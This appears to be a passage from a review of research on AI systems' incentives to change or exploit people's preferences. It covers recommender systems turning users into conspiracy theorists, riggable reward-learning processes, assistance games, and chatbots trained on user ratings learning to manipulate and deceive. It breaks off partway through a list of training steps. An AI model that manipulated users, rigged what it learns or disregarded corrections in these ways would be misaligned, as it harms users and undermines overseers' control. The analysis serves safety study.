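Each row gives Bob's opinion, while in one state, of what the system should do in both states. In his natural state, he wants it never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe them. When he is a conspiracy theorist, he wants it always to show them, even if he stops believing them.

Over three steps, the natural Bob would give a total of 30 to a system that never showed him conspiracy theories and −300 to one that always did. Bob as a conspiracy theorist would give the same two systems −300 and 300. No policy is best by both sets of scores. Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* when no policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach. Better information about Bob would not remove the ambiguity, because the example already assumes that the system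 knows all his scores.

Developers therefore have to choose whose scores count. One natural choice is to let Bob judge each step as he is at that step. This is the real-time objective:

R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R_θ₂(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … (H terms in all)

This objective differs from the ordinary formula for total reward only in the subscripts on R, which change as the person changes. It is attractive because the person who lives through a moment seems the right one to judge it. It is also close to what some existing systems maximise. A recommender system trained by reinforcement learning typically adds up clicks or some other sign of engagement, and each click comes from the user as she is at that moment.

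Bob starts in his natural state, so the system loses 100 points for the first conspiracy theory. By the next step he has become a conspiracy theorist and awards 100 points for each further theory. If the system does nothing, it earns 10 points a step.

| Horizon (steps) | Total if the system never shows conspiracy theories | Total if it always does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
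| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

With a horizon of one or two steps, the system does better to leave Bob alone. With a horizon of three or more, its best policy is to show him conspiracy theories at every step. The conspiracy theorist is easier to please, and his approval soon makes up for the natural Bob's disapproval, so the system gets more reward even if nobody rewards it for spreading the theories.

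In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues apply the same numbers to a different case. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While she is tired, she values a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. A nudge energises her, and she then values further nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100. The trainer's best policy under the real-time objective is to keep nudging her. Many people who object to what the system does to Bob would probably accept this, although some would find it paternalistic. The two cases are mathematically identical, so a developer could not use the model to justify stopping one and allowing the other. The objective rewards changing the person in both cases, but whether the change is acceptable depends on facts that the model leaves out.

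### Is the conspiracy theorist better off?

A defender of the real-time objective could accept this result, because if the scores are right, Bob gets 100 points a step as a conspiracy theorist and only 10 in his natural state, so the system may make him better off. Carroll and colleagues reply that this argument relies on two assumptions that philosophers and economists dispute. One is that a person's good over time is the sum of his good at each moment. The other is that a point awarded by the natural Bob is worth the same as a point awarded by the conspiracy theorist.

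How we compare points matters a great deal. If we divide all the conspiracy theorist's scores by five, he gives conspiracy theories 20 and inaction −20, and still ranks the system's policies in the same order. But the system now gains from the influence only from the 13th step instead of the third. If we divide his scores by ten, it never gains, however long the horizon. *Optimisation in manipulating humans* makes the general point that rescaling possible goals changes which of them a system would prefer the human to have. The choice of scale may make no difference to the system's objective if the system can't affect the human's goals, but if it can, the choice may determine what kind of person it turns her into.

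This makes Bob's example weaker as a prediction, since nobody knows how to put the two sets of scores on a common scale. But it doesn't help a defender of the real-time objective, who needs the right scale to claim that Bob is better off. A system trained on clicks or ratings doesn't need one, because it adds up whatever numbers it receives.

Another reply is that the natural Bob has understated how much he objects. If he would hate to become a conspiracy theorist for a thousand steps, he should score the first conspiracy theory far below −100. Any score below −89,900 would make the system leave him alone for the whole period. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting. If the natural Bob may adjust his score to get the result he wants, so may the conspiracy theorist, and the two could keep exaggerating their scores in response to each other forever.

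Carroll and colleagues also give an example in which the real-time objective favors influencing a person who always prefers that the system do nothing. In her original state, she gives inaction 5 and influence 0. After the influence, she gives inaction 25 and continued influence 20, so she prefers inaction by 5 points in both states. But over ten steps, a system that does nothing earns 50, and one that influences her at every step except the last earns 185, because the influence makes her score everything more generously and the objective counts this as a gain. Carroll and colleagues think that when every version of a person agrees about how she wants a system to behave, it should respect that, though one could say that the system has made her happier and that she is wrong to object.

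### A one-off cost and a lasting gain

Bob's case depends on invented numbers, but Carroll and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in a whole class of cases. Their Theorem 1 applies under these conditions:

- The model is finite, and every action has a certain result.
- The person has only two possible cognitive states, which we can call "before" and "after".
- She moves from before to after only if the system takes a particular action in some situation that it can reach, and she can never move back.

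The theorem compares long-run averages, meaning the total real-time reward divided by the number of steps as that number grows without limit. The real-time objective creates an influence incentive over any long enough horizon if some policy earns a higher average once the person is in the "after" state than any policy could earn by leaving her in the "before" state.

For example, suppose a music service has a user who loves rare live recordings, and it can find enough of them to earn 5 points a day. Alternatively, it could play her chart pop for 30 days, earning only 1 point a day, after which she would be a devoted pop fan and award 6 points a day permanently. The service would give up 4 points a day for 30 days, or 120 points. It would then gain an extra 1 point a day and recover this loss after another 120 days. Over any horizon longer than 150 days, the service would earn more by changing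 her taste.

The proof works in much the same way. In a finite model, the system can lose only a limited amount while getting the person into the "after" state. Once she is there, its advantage grows with every step and eventually exceeds that loss. A smaller advantage per step only makes this take longer. If the music service gained 0.01 points a day instead of 1, the change would still raise its total, but only after more than thirty years.

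The theorem therefore doesn't show that a system with a realistic horizon will have the incentive. Its conditions are also strict, and technically exclude Bob, who goes back to his natural state as soon as the system stops. Many systems also discount later rewards, counting them for less than earlier ones. This limits how much a lasting gain can be worth, so a large enough loss can outweigh it. But the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and Bob's case shows that the incentive can arise without them.

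### Why a short horizon is not a cure

An obvious remedy is to give the system a horizon of one step, making it what AI researchers call *myopic*. Its objective contains only the next reward, as judged by the person's current cognitive state, so it can't accept a lower reward now to make approval easier to get later. A myopic system would leave the natural Bob alone, because it would get a reward of 10 for doing nothing and −100 for showing him a conspiracy theory.

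However, if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using the system, a myopic system will keep him one, because it earns 100 by showing him another theory and −100 by doing nothing. Bob would return to his natural state if the system did nothing, so keeping him a conspiracy theorist is influence by the definition above, even though the system only gives him what he wants at the time.

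Some influence on preferences increases a system's reward immediately, and clickbait is the standard example. Carroll and colleagues describe a user who clicks on misleading headlines but then loses trust in the recommendations. To see how the horizon matters, suppose that a trusting user gives clickbait 3 points and ordinary news 2, but once she has seen clickbait, she gives news 1 and clickbait 0. A myopic system serves clickbait at the first step and news after that. Over ten steps it gets 12 points, while a system that served only news would get 20.

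A horizon of just two steps avoids this. Clickbait followed by news is worth 4 points, and news followed by clickbait is worth 5, so the system serves news now and plans to serve clickbait next. If it makes a new plan at every step, the same calculation leads it to serve news again each time, and it never serves the clickbait. In this case the longer horizon protects the user, because the system's objective includes the points it would lose by losing her trust.

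*Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from a model in which dissatisfied users may leave. In this model, the content that earns the most immediately does not necessarily keep people using the service. Carroll and colleagues offer some practical support, reporting that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait and that its tests were successful.

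Before 2024, researchers had given conflicting advice about horizons. Some recommended keeping systems myopic to avoid influence. Others pointed to cases where influence is worthwhile even at a horizon of one step, or where a longer horizon would remove it. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by distinguishing three effects of a longer horizon. It lets the system discover influence that takes many steps, such as teaching someone a difficult idea or slowly changing their tastes. It gives the system more time to make up for what it loses by influencing someone, as in Bob's case. It can also make the system account for harm that the influence does later, as with clickbait. The first two effects make influence more likely, and the third makes it less likely.

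Whether a system gains by influencing someone can depend on how many steps its horizon covers. In one of the paper's examples, the system must commit at the start either to leaving a person alone, which earns 1 point a step, or to influencing her. Influence earns −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, then 8, and keeps falling by one point a step. With a horizon of one step, the system can't change her. With two to five steps it can, but it earns less than it would by leaving her alone. With six steps, influence earns 10 points in total and leaving her alone earns 6. Influence continues to earn more up to a horizon of 15 steps. At 16 steps it earns 15 points against 16 for leaving her alone, and it earns less at every longer horizon. A developer who knew only that influence earned more at ten steps could not tell whether to lengthen or shorten the horizon to remove the incentive.

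Real systems can influence people in many ways at once, which makes it harder to choose a horizon. If a video service lengthens its recommender's horizon to get rid of clickbait, the recommender may learn to make viewing addictive. If the service then shortens the horizon to prevent addiction, the clickbait may come back. This example from Carroll and colleagues is hypothetical, and they say it is still unclear whether real recommender systems learn harmful long-term strategies.

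It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. In 2016, YouTube chose recommendations one at a time, but it chose each by predicting how much the user would watch in the rest of the session. Suppose developers release such a system, record how long people watch, retrain the predictions on the new data, and release it again. Each round, the system learns which videos lead to long sessions, given how it will choose later videos. Carroll and colleagues show that this cycle is equivalent to a standard method of reinforcement learning. If the predictions are accurate enough and users' behaviour doesn't shift for other reasons, the system ends up with the policy that is best over the whole session. In practice, predictions contain errors, audiences change, and services filter and reorder recommendations before anyone sees them. Nobody has measured how much this reduces the effect. Still,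 a system that picks one item at a time may not be myopic, because that depends on the period covered by the number it maximises.

### What has to be true for the incentive to matter

A real system will act on the incentive to make people easier to please only if it can shift their preferences, some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, and training produces this strategy.

The experiments described earlier give some evidence that AI systems can shift people's attitudes, but less evidence that they can shift deeper preferences, and many of the effects faded. Even a temporary change can benefit the system, however. In Bob's case, the system loses 110 points at the first step, compared with doing nothing, and gains 90 points at each later step, so it gains overall if it can keep him a conspiracy theorist for just two more steps. An assistant that someone uses every day could also renew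 a fading effect, although no experiment has tested this over a long period.

A system that learns from people has to show them something before they can judge it, and what it shows them may change how they judge. *An investigation into when agents may be incentivized to…*, a forum post about the manipulation of beliefs, argues that developers probably can't remove this influence completely and still get useful feedback. This seems right for an assistant whose users rate its answers, but less true of a system that learns only from choices people made before they used it.

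A model of one person also leaves out how people influence each other. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) examines the question for a whole population, including how the structure of social connections and the differences between people affect the outcome. If people pick up tastes from their friends, a system could change the tastes of someone who has never used it.

Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. In one example from Carroll and colleagues, a human and a robot make onion soup together in a cooking game. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate. The human gets a bonus from doing the job she prefers, and each time she does a job she comes to like it more. Suppose she starts out caring only about plates. A robot that maximises the real-time objective can gain by standing in front of the plates until she gives up and carries onions. After one onion,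 her preference is evenly split between the jobs. After three, onions have seven-eighths of the weight. The robot has changed her preference just by blocking her way, without telling her anything. She can now enjoy three deliveries per soup instead of one, so the robot earns a higher score.

The easiest person to satisfy would be one who approved of everything the system did. *Optimisation in manipulating humans* calls such a person a "yes-man", and contrasts him with an "engineered fanatic", whom the system has made to want one particular thing. The post first proposes a test for manipulation, but concludes that it fails because it would not reveal a yes-man. The test checks whether small changes in how developers define the system's objective would lead it to produce a person with different values. This might reveal a fanatic, because what he is fanatical about would depend on such details,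 but a yes-man suits a system with almost any objective.

A developer who looked only at approval would have the same difficulty with a yes-man as with Alice. For this reason, *Constructive Alignment* (2026) objects to defining alignment solely as satisfying expressed preferences.

The remaining condition is that training finds the strategy. So far we have considered the best policy for an objective, but training often produces one that scores lower. To learn to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, a system would have to show him conspiracy theories during training despite the early penalty, and keep doing so until its scores rose. Training would then have to connect the higher scores with the choice that caused them. This is easy in a model with two actions and three steps. It is much harder if the reward comes months later, after thousands of other recommendations and a change of job. Training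 should find the strategy far more easily when influencing the user raises the score within one conversation.

But a system can learn such a strategy without any concept of preferences or influence. It only needs data in which certain sequences of actions precede higher rewards. A large recommender system also learns from millions of people, so it could pick up a pattern too faint for anyone to notice in a single user. Carroll and colleagues describe their examples as proofs that these failures can exist, and leave the question of how often they happen to experiments with real human data.

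## Systems that learn an objective while acting on it

In Bob's case, the system knew every score he could give, and it gained by changing him. A system that is still learning what someone wants can go wrong even if that person's preferences never change. Suppose a robot must deliver a parcel to its owner's home or office, and its developers have defined the right address as whichever one she names when the robot asks. She has always wanted the parcel at the office, but the office is further away and the robot loses points for using energy, so it scores higher if she says "home". If it can get her to say so by pressuring her or by asking when she is distracted, its best policy is to do that. A version of this example appears in the discussion under Armstrong's *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016), a post about systems that infer preferences from behaviour.

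The robot would not have this opportunity if its developers had fixed the address before switching it on. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study systems that learn their reward function while pursuing it. There is good reason to build such systems, because a first attempt at a reward function usually has loopholes, and a person watching the system can correct these as the system finds them. But the system's score then depends on that person's corrections, which its actions can affect.

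### When a system can steer what it learns

In this framework, a learning process is a rule for turning experience into an objective. It takes a complete history h, which is the full record of what the system did and observed, and gives a probability to each reward function R that might be the right one:

P(R | h)

The system starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each environment it might be in. An environment, written μ, determines how the world responds to the system's actions, including how people answer its questions.

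In the running example, a child decides whether to become a banker or a doctor by asking one parent. The child treats the first answer as final. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so the child gets a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor". Each parent may give either answer, so there are four possible environments.

The process is *uninfluenceable* if the right career is a fact about the environment, and asking only helps the child find out what it is. In symbols, there must be some rule P(R | μ) that assigns reward functions to environments, such that for every history

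P(R | h) = sum over all μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

The child's actions enter the right-hand side only through h, where they provide evidence about which environment the child is in. They can't change which career is right in that environment.

Being *unriggable* is a weaker condition. It concerns the reward function that the child can expect to end up with on average, where an even mixture of the two careers pays half of what each would pay. Let e(h) be the average of the candidate reward functions after history h, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if

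sum over all h of P(h | history so far, π) × e(h)

is the same for every policy π, whatever the history so far. If some policy can change this average, the process is *riggable*.

The child's process can be any of these, depending on what the child believes about the parents:

| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
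| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

If the parents are sure to agree, the child will learn the same thing from either of them. But if the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask, and does better by asking the mother. Armstrong and colleagues say that the child is not really learning in this second case.

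When all four combinations of answers are equally likely, each parent is equally likely to name either career, so the child can't make one career more likely by choosing whom to ask. But the right career still can't be a fact about the environment. Consider the environment in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who asks the mother becomes certain that banking is right without knowing what the father would have said, and a child who asks the father becomes certain in the same way that medicine is right. If the right career were a fact about the environment, both careers would have to be right in this one. Since they can't both be, the child's choice of parent must help decide which is right.

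The child can't exploit this, but only because the child doesn't know what either parent thinks. If the child could overhear the mother praising bankers and then choose whom to ask, the process would become riggable. So a learning process may be unriggable for a system that predicts people badly but riggable for one that predicts them well.

### A coin toss that the system can reverse

Even an unriggable process can go badly wrong. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides which side a system plays in a chess game. On heads, the system plays white and its reward function gives 1 if white wins. On tails, it plays black and its reward function gives 1 if white fails to win. Before the toss, the system can take an action that swaps the two reward functions without swapping the sides. It would then be rewarded for failing to win as white, or for letting white win when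 it plays black.

Losing a game of chess on purpose is much easier than winning one, so the best policy is to make the swap and then lose. Yet the process passes the test for being unriggable, because the system has a one-half chance of ending up with the reward function that favours white whether or not it makes the swap. The test depends only on the average over both results of the toss, while the damage comes from how the reward function matches the side the system is playing.

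Theorem 4 makes unriggable processes look better than this example suggests. It shows that for any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward function e(h) after every history. The uninfluenceable process may need a larger set of environments, but the probabilities of what the system will observe stay the same. Because a policy's expected score depends only on the average reward functions, the same policies are best under both processes.

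The theorem does not show that the new process learns an objective people would recognise as right. For the child who finds all four combinations equally likely, Armstrong and colleagues build the matching process as follows. If both parents would say "banker", the right reward function is one and a half times the banker's minus half the doctor's. If both would say "doctor", the weights are swapped, and if they disagree, it is half of each. The algebra works because a child who hears "banker" from the mother is equally likely to be in an environment where the father agrees or one where he doesn't, and the average of the two reward functions is exactly the banker's. But when both parents would say "banker", the reward function penalises being a doctor, which neither parent would recommend.

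The theorem also applies to the chess example, where it gives an uninfluenceable process in which the coin may land differently depending on what the system does beforehand. The best policy is still to make the swap and lose, so a process can meet the formal definition of uninfluenceable and still reward the wrong behaviour. Protecting people takes both an objective that the system can't alter and a sensible account of what determines that objective.

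### Accepting a certain loss

Riggable processes have a further fault. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and must now pay a penalty of 1 for asking the mother. The penalty applies whichever career turns out to be right:

| | Reward if banking is right | Reward if medicine is right |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

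Asking the father scores 1 point higher than asking the mother by the standards of either career. But a child who asks the father will become a doctor and get 1 point, while a child who asks the mother will become a banker and get 9. The best policy is therefore to ask the mother, despite the certain loss of 1 point by either standard.

One could write the arrangement as a single reward function that gives 9 for asking the mother and 1 for asking the father, and by that function the child makes no mistake. Armstrong and colleagues point out that nobody could tell from this function whether the learning process behind it was riggable. They object to the process because it lets the child's choice of which parent to ask determine the standard for judging that choice.

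They prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never accepts a guaranteed loss of this kind. They also prove, in Theorem 7, that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions makes the best policy accept such a loss. Relabelling replaces each reward function with another but leaves the rest of the process unchanged, so the same histories still point to the same labels.

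No riggable process is therefore safe for every set of rewards that people might use it to learn, though some riggable processes do not lead to a certain loss with the rewards they actually have. Without the penalty, for example, the child loses nothing by asking the mother. The proof also uses new reward functions constructed so that each gives 1 point less for the action the system prefers than for an alternative. Such rewards may be rare in practice, and the theorem does not establish how often a system would encounter them.

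### What a learning algorithm did in a small grid

Armstrong and colleagues also simulated the career example on a grid of twelve squares. The father is one square west of the starting point, the mother two squares east, a pile of money one square north, and a stethoscope one square south. The banker's reward function gives 10 for reaching the money, the doctor's gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope, and both deduct 0.1 for each move. The first parent the agent reaches tells it which reward function is right. Until then, the learning process assigns each a probability of one half.

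They trained two agents with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates by trial and error how much reward each action leads to in each situation. The ordinary agent used the learning process just described. The counterfactual agent took the right career to be whatever the mother would say if asked, whether or not it visited her. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct when they compared the two:

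| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent learned to do | Its score by its own process | Its true score | The counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visit the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Ask the father and do as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
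| They agree, either answer equally likely | Ask the father and do as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother was certain to say "banker", the ordinary agent still walked two squares to her, two squares back and one square to the money, losing 0.5. It made this pointless trip because the learning process responded only to answers the agent had actually received. The counterfactual agent went straight to the money and lost only 0.1.

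When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary agent got its highest nominal score by never asking. Until it asked, it valued the money at 5, half of 10, so it could take the money at once and score 4.9. Visiting the father and then fetching the stethoscope would have earned it 0.7. But medicine was the right career, and the doctor's reward function gave the money no value, so the agent's true score was −0.1. It avoided asking because the answer would have removed the 50% chance that the money was worth 10.

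When all four combinations were equally likely, the process was unriggable and the agent had no way to favour banking. It asked the father because he was nearer. Under its own process, it had equal chances of scoring 9.7 and 0.7, for an expected average of 5.2. But the parents disagreed half the time, and the agent then fetched the wrong object and scored −0.3, so its true average was 2.45. The counterfactual agent made the longer trip to the mother and averaged 5.0.

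An ordinary algorithm found such strategies by trial and error, which partly answers the doubt about whether training would find them. But it had only 36 situations to learn about (twelve squares times three states of belief), and no attempt took more than ten moves. The "true" scores also depend on treating the mother as the authority. If the researchers had picked the father, the ordinary agent's 5.2 in the third row would have been correct.

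### Learning what people would have said

Armstrong and colleagues propose a remedy that builds on earlier work by Armstrong and by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, and they illustrate it with the counterfactual agent. In their example, a system told to maximise the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago can't alter what it is trying to learn, but if it is told to maximise the reward that will be in the envelope an hour from now, it can write the note itself. The counterfactual agent is told to maximise the reward that *would have been* in the envelope in an hour if it had never been turned on. It could still write its own note, but it would learn nothing by doing so about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

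To apply this to any learning process, developers choose a default policy π₀, which may be doing nothing or may be some particular way of asking. For each environment, they define the right reward function as the one that the original process would have produced under the default:

P(R | μ) = sum over all h of P(h | π₀, μ) × P(R | h)

The new process is uninfluenceable, because what would have happened under π₀ in a given environment doesn't depend on what the system does. In the grid, the default was to walk east until the agent reached the mother, so her answer became the correct one. The mathematics requires a default but doesn't determine which one, and a default of walking west would have made the father's answer correct instead.

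A second difficulty is that nobody observes the counterfactual. The grid agent could work out what the mother would say, or visit her and hear it. An assistant that has spent three years helping someone run her life would have to estimate what she would want now if it had never been switched on, and neither of them could check the estimate. Developers would also have to define the terms of the instruction precisely. Armstrong and colleagues point out that even "asking a parent" requires specifying what counts as asking and what counts as a parent.

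The most serious drawback is that the system may disregard corrections. Suppose a cleaning robot starts throwing away old letters and its owner tells it to stop. If the robot had never been switched on, she would have had no reason to object. A strict counterfactual process with inaction as its default would therefore treat her order as irrelevant, except as a clue to what she already wanted. That clue may be enough if the robot has a good model of why people object to things, but otherwise her order might not change its behaviour.

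Armstrong and colleagues write that a learning process people can modify while the system is running will almost certainly be riggable, so an unriggable process requires developers to settle a great deal rigorously in advance. But people usually supervise a system as it learns because developers can't settle everything in advance. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for processes that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and modify, and leave open whether any exist.

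Its appendix describes another repair, which removes the incentive by adding a correction that cancels any shift an action would cause in the expected reward function. Suppose the grid agent can either become a banker outright or ask a parent who is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", and the default is banking. After the correction, an agent that asks and hears "banker" is left with one and a half times the banker's reward function minus half the doctor's. If it hears "doctor", it is left with half of each. The money is then worth 5 and the stethoscope 0.5, so the agent takes the money even though the parent said "doctor". The agent no longer gains by avoiding the question, but it also no longer interprets the answer as the parent intended.

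Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier proposed restricting the system's actions instead. They wanted to prevent wireheading, in which a system takes over the sensor that reports its reward. Their system would treat the reward signal as evidence about a utility function. The constraint on its actions refers only to the system's own beliefs, so developers would not have to list the forbidden actions.

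### Whether an assistance game escapes the problem

In an assistance game, the assistant starts out uncertain about a reward function that only the human knows. The assistant's actions can't change that function in either of the two papers described here, though the game otherwise seems to have the right structure for studying malleable preferences. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which introduced the best-known version, describes the human's reward parameters as "static". *AssistanceZero* (2025) scales the method up to about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible sets of reward parameters, but still draws one set at the start of each game.

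In his 2016 post, Armstrong nevertheless argued that such an assistant would learn manipulatively. If it treated people as perfectly rational, and could predict and control what they did, it could make them confirm whichever reward function was easiest to maximise. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that he could not construct a Bayesian assistant that behaved this way. If the person's values are settled before the assistant first acts, its current estimate of them must equal the average it expects of its later estimates, whatever it does. It therefore can't expect to push its beliefs in a chosen direction.

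Jessica Taylor, another participant in the discussion, illustrated the point with an example. Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 40% chance that a person likes heroin, and an 80% chance that she will report her taste correctly, whether or not it has given her any. Heroin is worth 5 to her if she likes it and −5 if she doesn't. If she says she likes it, Bayes' rule raises the 40% to about 73%, and if she says she doesn't, it falls to about 14%. The assistant expects the first answer 44% of the time and the second 56%, so its updated estimate is still 40% on average. Giving her heroin has an expected value of −1 and produces no better information than asking, so the assistant does not give it to her.

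The assistant's model is wrong, because people who have been given heroin often want more. If someone gave her the drug anyway and she asked for more, the assistant would raise its estimate to 73% and conclude that another dose was worth about 2.3 points. Taylor accepted that an assistant that had already caused the craving would take it as confirmation. So the fixed-values assumption removes the incentive to create the craving, but it doesn't prevent the assistant from misreading a craving it causes by accident.

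The incentive would return if the assistant used one model to predict what she will say and a different one to interpret it. The first model would correctly predict that a dose makes her ask for more, and the second would naively count her request as evidence that she had liked heroin all along. The assistant would then expect to gain by giving her the first dose. Taylor and Christiano objected that nobody had proposed such a design, and that the natural approach is a single model in which a person's values help explain her behaviour. Armstrong answered that he had not seen a decent proposal for such a model, and that most methods people had suggested for learning values did not meet the condition Christiano relied on. Christiano seems right about assistance games as their designers define them. A real system would have the same protection only if it used one consistent model of the person,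 and that depends on how developers built and trained it.

An assistant can affect what a person does without changing what the person wants. In one example from *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021), a human is trying to reach a target in a maze, and the learning agent can unlock doors but doesn't know where the target is. Its choice of doors changes the human's route, and some choices reveal more about the target than others. The target stays in the same place throughout, so this influence helps the agent learn.

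The person may also be finding out what she likes, as Russell would be if he tasted durian. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulates people who learn the value of their options by trying them. An assistant with a correct model of how they learned improved the results of all four imperfect learning strategies in the experiment. But an assistant that assumed that they already knew what they wanted and that they made only occasional mistakes could leave them worse off than they would be with no help. In Russell's terms, these people's preferences were updating rather than changing, but the static assumption about their behaviour still did harm.

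*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets the human's preferences change from one round to the next. If both players use the paper's learning methods, their average reward over many rounds approaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient method can guarantee more unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. But the guarantee requires the whole sequence of preferences to be fixed before the game begins, so preferences can't change in response to anything either player does.

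The paper proves that the guarantee fails without this condition. Suppose the human may want any of three things but has only two signals for telling the assistant which. In hindsight, a fixed code for the two most common wants would always have succeeded in at least two-thirds of rounds. But an opponent who chooses each new preference based on the history can limit the human and assistant to succeeding half the time, so they fall short by at least a sixth of a point per round, however long the game lasts. The result shows that a guarantee for drifting preferences need not carry over to preferences that respond to what happens. It is not about assistants that manipulate people, because the opponent in the proof is a hostile "nature" that exploits the inability of the human and assistant to coordinate their random choices.

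The measure of success in these games would also fail to detect manipulation. It compares what the two players earned with the best they could have earned given the preferences that actually occurred. If an assistant had made its user easier to please, its score would depend on how well it satisfied her new preferences.

An assistant can change Bob's preferences while it is learning them. Suppose it doesn't know at first whether he is in his natural state, but soon works it out from his behaviour. Under the real-time objective that Carroll and colleagues describe, it still does best by turning him into a conspiracy theorist, even if its beliefs about what he wants are accurate at every step. If the developers instead fixed the objective as whatever Bob wanted at the start, the assistant couldn't alter it, but Bob might get something he no longer wants, like the girl who gets a pony after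 losing interest in ponies.

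## What systems learn when they are trained on users' approval

Researchers have tested whether training finds strategies that exploit people, first with simulated news feeds and later with chatbots.

A system can win approval without changing what anyone wants. Suppose Alice, who is trying to eat better, asks her assistant whether to order a burger. The assistant can exploit a preference she already has by encouraging her craving for one. It can deceive her by claiming that the burger is healthy. Or it can change her preferences so that she no longer cares about eating well. She might give the same thumbs-up in each case, so researchers who measure only approval can't tell which one happened.

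### Simulated news feeds

A news feed scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by making better predictions or by making its audience more predictable. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when learning algorithms do the latter. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is the paper's term for a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data. Such a change isn't always bad. A good collision alarm, for example, changes its data by preventing crashes.

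Krueger and colleagues distinguish between an incentive that exists and one that a learning algorithm responds to. A feed might gain by changing its users, but if its training considers only the next click, it may never learn to do so. The researchers call such an incentive *hidden*. They worry that developers could cause the algorithm to respond to it by changing the training method, even without changing the objective.

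The researchers tested this with a small game in which an agent either cooperates or defects in each round. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point in that round and raises it by a full point in the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points a round, and one that always defects averages −½. They told the agent to maximise only the current round's reward, which always favours defecting, and with an ordinary learning algorithm it almost always defected. They then added population-based training, which trains many agents at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Agents then often cooperated, because those that had happened to cooperate earlier were receiving the higher reward when the method compared scores.

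Cooperation is harmless in this game, but it has the same structure as changing a user at a short-term cost. Even Q-learning without a population cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It tended to repeat its last action, so most of its data came from cooperating after cooperating, which earns 0, and defecting after defecting, which earns −½. Setting a system's horizon to one step therefore doesn't guarantee that it will behave myopically.

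Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news feed. Showing someone an article made them more interested in that kind of article, and people used the service more often the more the top article interested them. Population-based training produced accurate predictions sooner, but users' interests drifted faster and further, and the audience changed faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those from population-based training caused more drift than equally accurate ones from ordinary training.

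Some of this involves no change in anyone's preferences, because a feed can make its audience more predictable by driving other people away. The drift in interests is a change in preferences, but the researchers wrote the rule that produced it. Their result shows how the training method affects the amount of drift, not whether real articles change real readers this way. They also tried moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner would get any later reward its actions produced. This worked in the game but not in the news feed.

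Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied recommenders whose stated objective is long-term engagement. They define user tampering as manipulating a user's opinions through recommendations as part of a policy for maximising that engagement. In their causal diagram, a recommendation affects the user's interests, which the system never observes directly, and those interests affect later clicks. Two students might click on the same three articles about student politics, one because she cares about politics and the other because his friends are in the photographs. The system would have identical records of them, although they would probably respond differently to an article about national politics.

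Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that no practical redesign of these records would remove the path through the user's interests. In their simulation of political recommendations, a Q-learning algorithm consistently learned to polarise users early on, so that later recommendations matching their new views would succeed more reliably. This resembles Bob's case, except that the algorithm found the strategy by trial and error. But the simulation was much smaller than a real service, and they designed it to reproduce a known cause of opinion shift. They also use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, so a polarised user might have new beliefs without new preferences. Neither study provides the evidence about real recommender systems that the 2021 forum post asked for.

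### Training a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down

A chatbot can influence people in many more ways than a news feed can, because it can write almost anything. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of what chatbots learn from users' ratings. The test used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that Meta had already trained to behave safely and that is far less capable than current chatbots.

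Each round of their training had four steps:

1. The chatbot talked with simulated users for one or two exchanges.
2. Another language model, instructed to take the user's point of view, rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
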